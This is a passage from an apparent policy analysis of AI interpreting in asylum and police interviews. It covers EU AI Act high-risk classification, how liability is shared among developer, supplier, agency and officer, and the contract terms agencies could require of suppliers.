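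Ohio's Supreme Court has considered a narrower rule. It would allow generative AI to assist with translation and interpreting in legal settings, but not in any "substantive legal proceeding, case, or court function". The rule's scope would depend largely on how courts defined "substantive", including whether the term covered a conversation about a filing deadline.

### Two readings of the EU AI Act

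The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including some in asylum, policing and the courts. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system in certain cases, including when it only performs a task preparatory to an assessment. Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, gives the translation of initial documents as an example of such a task.

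The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, do not mention live interpreting in interviews. A supplier seeking the exemption and an applicant's lawyer opposing it could both find support in them.

The supplier would point to the Commission's examples for asylum cases, in which systems that transcribe interviews, translate the transcripts or produce neutral summaries count as preparatory and are therefore exempt. It could describe live interpreting as the same work done faster, and note that the officer still judges the claim. Classification also depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and providers do not intend their systems to mistranslate. In its section on courts, the Commission adds that a transcription system is not high-risk merely because its errors could affect fundamental rights.

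The applicant's lawyer would argue that an AI interpreter falls within the high-risk category, which covers systems that assist in examining asylum applications. The Commission includes early steps, such as analysing what someone said in an interview, if they are relevant to the decision. Exemptions from the high-risk rules "must be interpreted narrowly", and a task counts as preparatory only if it comes before the assessment and poses very little risk to it. The lawyer would argue that interpreting an asylum interview doesn't meet this test, because the officer is already assessing the account and each translation affects what she asks next.

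The main difference between live interpreting and translating a transcript is that errors in live interpreting change the questions and answers. When software translates a transcript badly, someone can translate the answers again, because the interviewee has already heard and answered the real questions. After a bad live rendition, a new translation cannot recover what the interviewee would have said if the questions had been interpreted correctly.

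The Commission's draft also withdraws the exemption from a system that introduces elements "not contained in the applicant's statements", as an AI interpreter does when it hallucinates. If this limit concerns what the provider designed the system to do, an occasional hallucination would not remove the exemption. If it concerns the system's output, few AI interpreters could be sure of qualifying. The emphasis on intended purpose favours the first reading.

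The stronger reading is that live AI interpreting in asylum interviews is high-risk, because it shapes the evidence and the exemption is meant to be narrow. But providers make the first assessment themselves, so a provider could rely on the exemption until a regulator or court disagreed. It would have to document its reasons and register the system, but the Act puts registrations for asylum and policing in a non-public section of the database.

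In its draft, the Commission includes in the asylum category systems that help an authority examine complaints about procedural fairness, such as complaints about interpretation. So software that helped to assess a complaint about bad interpreting could be high-risk even if the AI interpreter that caused the complaint was exempt.

A supplier could also lose the exemption by adding features. The Commission assesses connected systems as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision. An AI interpreter combined with a tool that flags contradictions in the applicant's account would probably be high-risk, even if the interpreter alone would have been exempt.

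AI interpreters used in police interviews may not need the exemption. The policing uses in Annex III cover lie detection, profiling, assessing the reliability of evidence, and predicting who will offend or become a victim. The Commission's draft puts translation and transcription outside the category on evidence. An AI interpreter that only translated and transcribed would therefore probably not be high-risk, even in a murder investigation. Adding a score for truthfulness would bring it within the lie detection category. A murder suspect could thus have less protection than an asylum applicant, although a mistranslation could do the suspect at least as much harm.

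### What high-risk status would change

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must assess and reduce its risks, prepare technical documentation, declare that the system meets the Act's requirements and register it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the organisation using the system, the deployer, has lighter duties, including telling the people affected about the AI and assigning competent staff to oversee it.

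An agency can become a provider without developing a system itself, for example by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose or by putting its own name on someone else's high-risk system. An asylum authority that used a general-purpose language model to interpret its interviews might take on the provider's duties, including documenting the risks of a model it had not trained and could not inspect.

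Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for these duties for Annex III systems, instead of 2 August 2026. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, systems intended for public authorities that are in use before then must comply by 2 August 2030. An authority that introduced an AI interpreter in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before these duties applied, provided its design did not change significantly.

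The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final, though Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that regulators will use them as a benchmark. The duties in the directive and the asylum regulation already apply, whatever a system's classification under the AI Act.

### Who controls what, and who can know

Suppose again that a man says "I could not go to the police" and an AI interpreter renders it as "I did not go to the police". The developer trained the model that produced the wrong sentence. The supplier, which may be the same company, built the interpreting product around that model and sold it. The agency chose to use the product, and the officer conducted the interview.

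| Party | What it controls | What it can know | What it usually cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, model updates | Languages with little data, known types of failure | What anyone said in this interview |
| Supplier | Choice of model, settings, warnings, logs | Versions in use, faults reported by other customers | Which facts decide an asylum claim |
| Agency | Whether to use AI, testing, recordings, access to human interpreters | Test results, complaints, what the decision depends on | Changes that the supplier does not announce |
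| Officer | Questions, pace, when to stop | Visible confusion, contradictions | Whether a fluent rendition is correct |

The officer is present when the error occurs but has the least chance of detecting it. She can be at fault for ignoring obvious confusion or a rule to call a human interpreter. It would be unreasonable to blame her for accepting a plausible translation from a language she does not know, especially if her employer told her the system was reliable.

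The agency should be responsible to the interviewee for errors, because it has a legal duty to provide interpreting and cannot transfer that duty by buying a product. It can then try to recover its costs from the supplier. Responsibility works in roughly the same way when a contractor supplies human interpreters, except that the interpreter can also be held personally responsible. Biel (2026), in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation*, notes that many countries hold legal translators professionally, and sometimes legally, responsible for their work. She argues that legal accountability calls for AI that supports a translator's judgement rather than unsupervised automation. When an AI interpreter replaces the person in an interview, no one exercises the judgement that a translator would be held responsible for.

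Suppliers' terms tend to leave customers to bear losses from translation errors. Google, for example, provides a notice for its Cloud Translation customers to display. The notice disclaims all warranties about the translations, including their accuracy and reliability. The American border agency's app, which runs on Google's service, gives travellers no such warning.

A disclaimer of this kind is not unreasonable for a company that sells a general translation service, since it cannot know whether a customer will translate a menu or a confession. But a supplier that markets an interpreter for police interviews has chosen that use, so it has less excuse for refusing to accept responsibility for errors there. English law allows courts to strike down some unreasonable exclusions in standard business terms, although this helps the agency that signed the contract more than the applicant, who is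 not a party to it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not cover a wrongly refused asylum claim as a loss in itself. The directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers of defective software liable, without proof of negligence, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A patient injured because of a mistranslated dose might therefore be able to claim compensation.

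### Regulation at the point of use

Answering a parliamentary question, a technology minister gave the UK government's position that most AI systems, including machine translation, are best regulated at the point of use and in context. There is a good argument for this, because software that is harmless at a reception desk can be dangerous in an interview under caution. The policing regulator is also better placed than a general AI regulator to know the difference.

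Nunes Vieira, whose research showed how often public service staff use translation apps without guidance, accepts that the right choice depends on context but objects to leaving it to individual staff. They use these apps under pressure, often because no interpreter has come, and he argues that an institution fails if it gives them no chance to discuss the risks and then holds them individually responsible. He also doubts that a written policy can prescribe what to do in every case. He thinks that staff need training and properly funded interpreters, and that developers will not hold themselves accountable voluntarily.

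These positions are compatible only if someone with authority acts at the point of use. For asylum interviews, the Home Office would need to set a rule on when officers may use AI, and support it with tests and a budget for human interpreters. If the phrase means only that each officer should use good judgement, responsibility falls on the person in the table who is least able to know how accurate the system is.

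The phrase "human in the loop" has a similar weakness. Norris used it in April 2026 to describe the Home Office's approach to AI in asylum cases, but said the department was not then using AI to transcribe interviews. An officer who speaks only English cannot oversee the translation just by being present, because she cannot check it. The Commission also says in its draft guidelines that adding human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

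### Contract terms

A contract can settle some questions the law leaves open. It should first state what the system will be used for, such as live interpreting of asylum interviews between Tigrinya and English. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider says in its contracts, instructions and marketing. If the contract describes only a general communication tool, the supplier can later say that the agency misused it, and the agency may itself become the provider.

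The supplier should then promise a maximum rate of critical errors for each language and direction of interpretation. This promise is of little use without a test large enough to show whether the system meets it. The agency and independent bilingual scorers should decide what counts as critical, since the supplier would benefit from a narrow definition.

The terms on notice of updates and access to the approved version should also cover any model the supplier buys from another company. The supplier can meet those terms only if the model's developer has agreed to the same terms with the supplier, so the agency should ask to see that agreement.

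Auditors need access to the full interview record. They also need permission to publish what they find, because some software licences forbid customers to publish test results. The contract should also bar the supplier from keeping the speech or training on it. Staff who use a public tool can still expose confidential material. Biel recalls that in 2017 employees of the Norwegian oil company Statoil used a free online translator, and contracts, dismissal letters and passwords became searchable on Google.

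A duty to report incidents should cover faults found by any customer. If a police force in one country finds that the system drops negations in a certain dialect, an asylum authority elsewhere needs to know within days. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to regulators, including some breaches of fundamental rights. For other systems, the contract may be the only source of such a duty. Reports should identify the versions and languages affected.

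Most contracts give interviewees no enforceable rights, because interviewees are not parties to them. In English law, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 allows a contract to give such rights to outsiders, but commercial contracts routinely exclude them. An agency could insist that its contract include these rights for people harmed by a critical error.

Money would often be the wrong remedy for a refused applicant, who needs a corrected record, a new interview with a human interpreter and protection from removal in the meantime. Only the agency can provide these. It should publicly commit to providing them, and charge the supplier for the cost when the system failed to meet its promised accuracy. If the agency has lost the recording, it should not use a disputed rendition against the interviewee. This would extend the reasoning of C-564/19 to asylum. In that case, the accused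 did not bear the consequences of interpreting that nobody could assess.

Suppliers will resist some of these terms, and a single police force has little power to change a large technology company's standard contract, so agencies could buy jointly, as they often do for other services. To get any offer at all, they may also have to accept a cap on what the supplier pays them, but the cap must not limit what the agency owes the interviewee. If a supplier will promise an error rate for Spanish but not for Tigrinya, the agency should buy the system for Spanish only.
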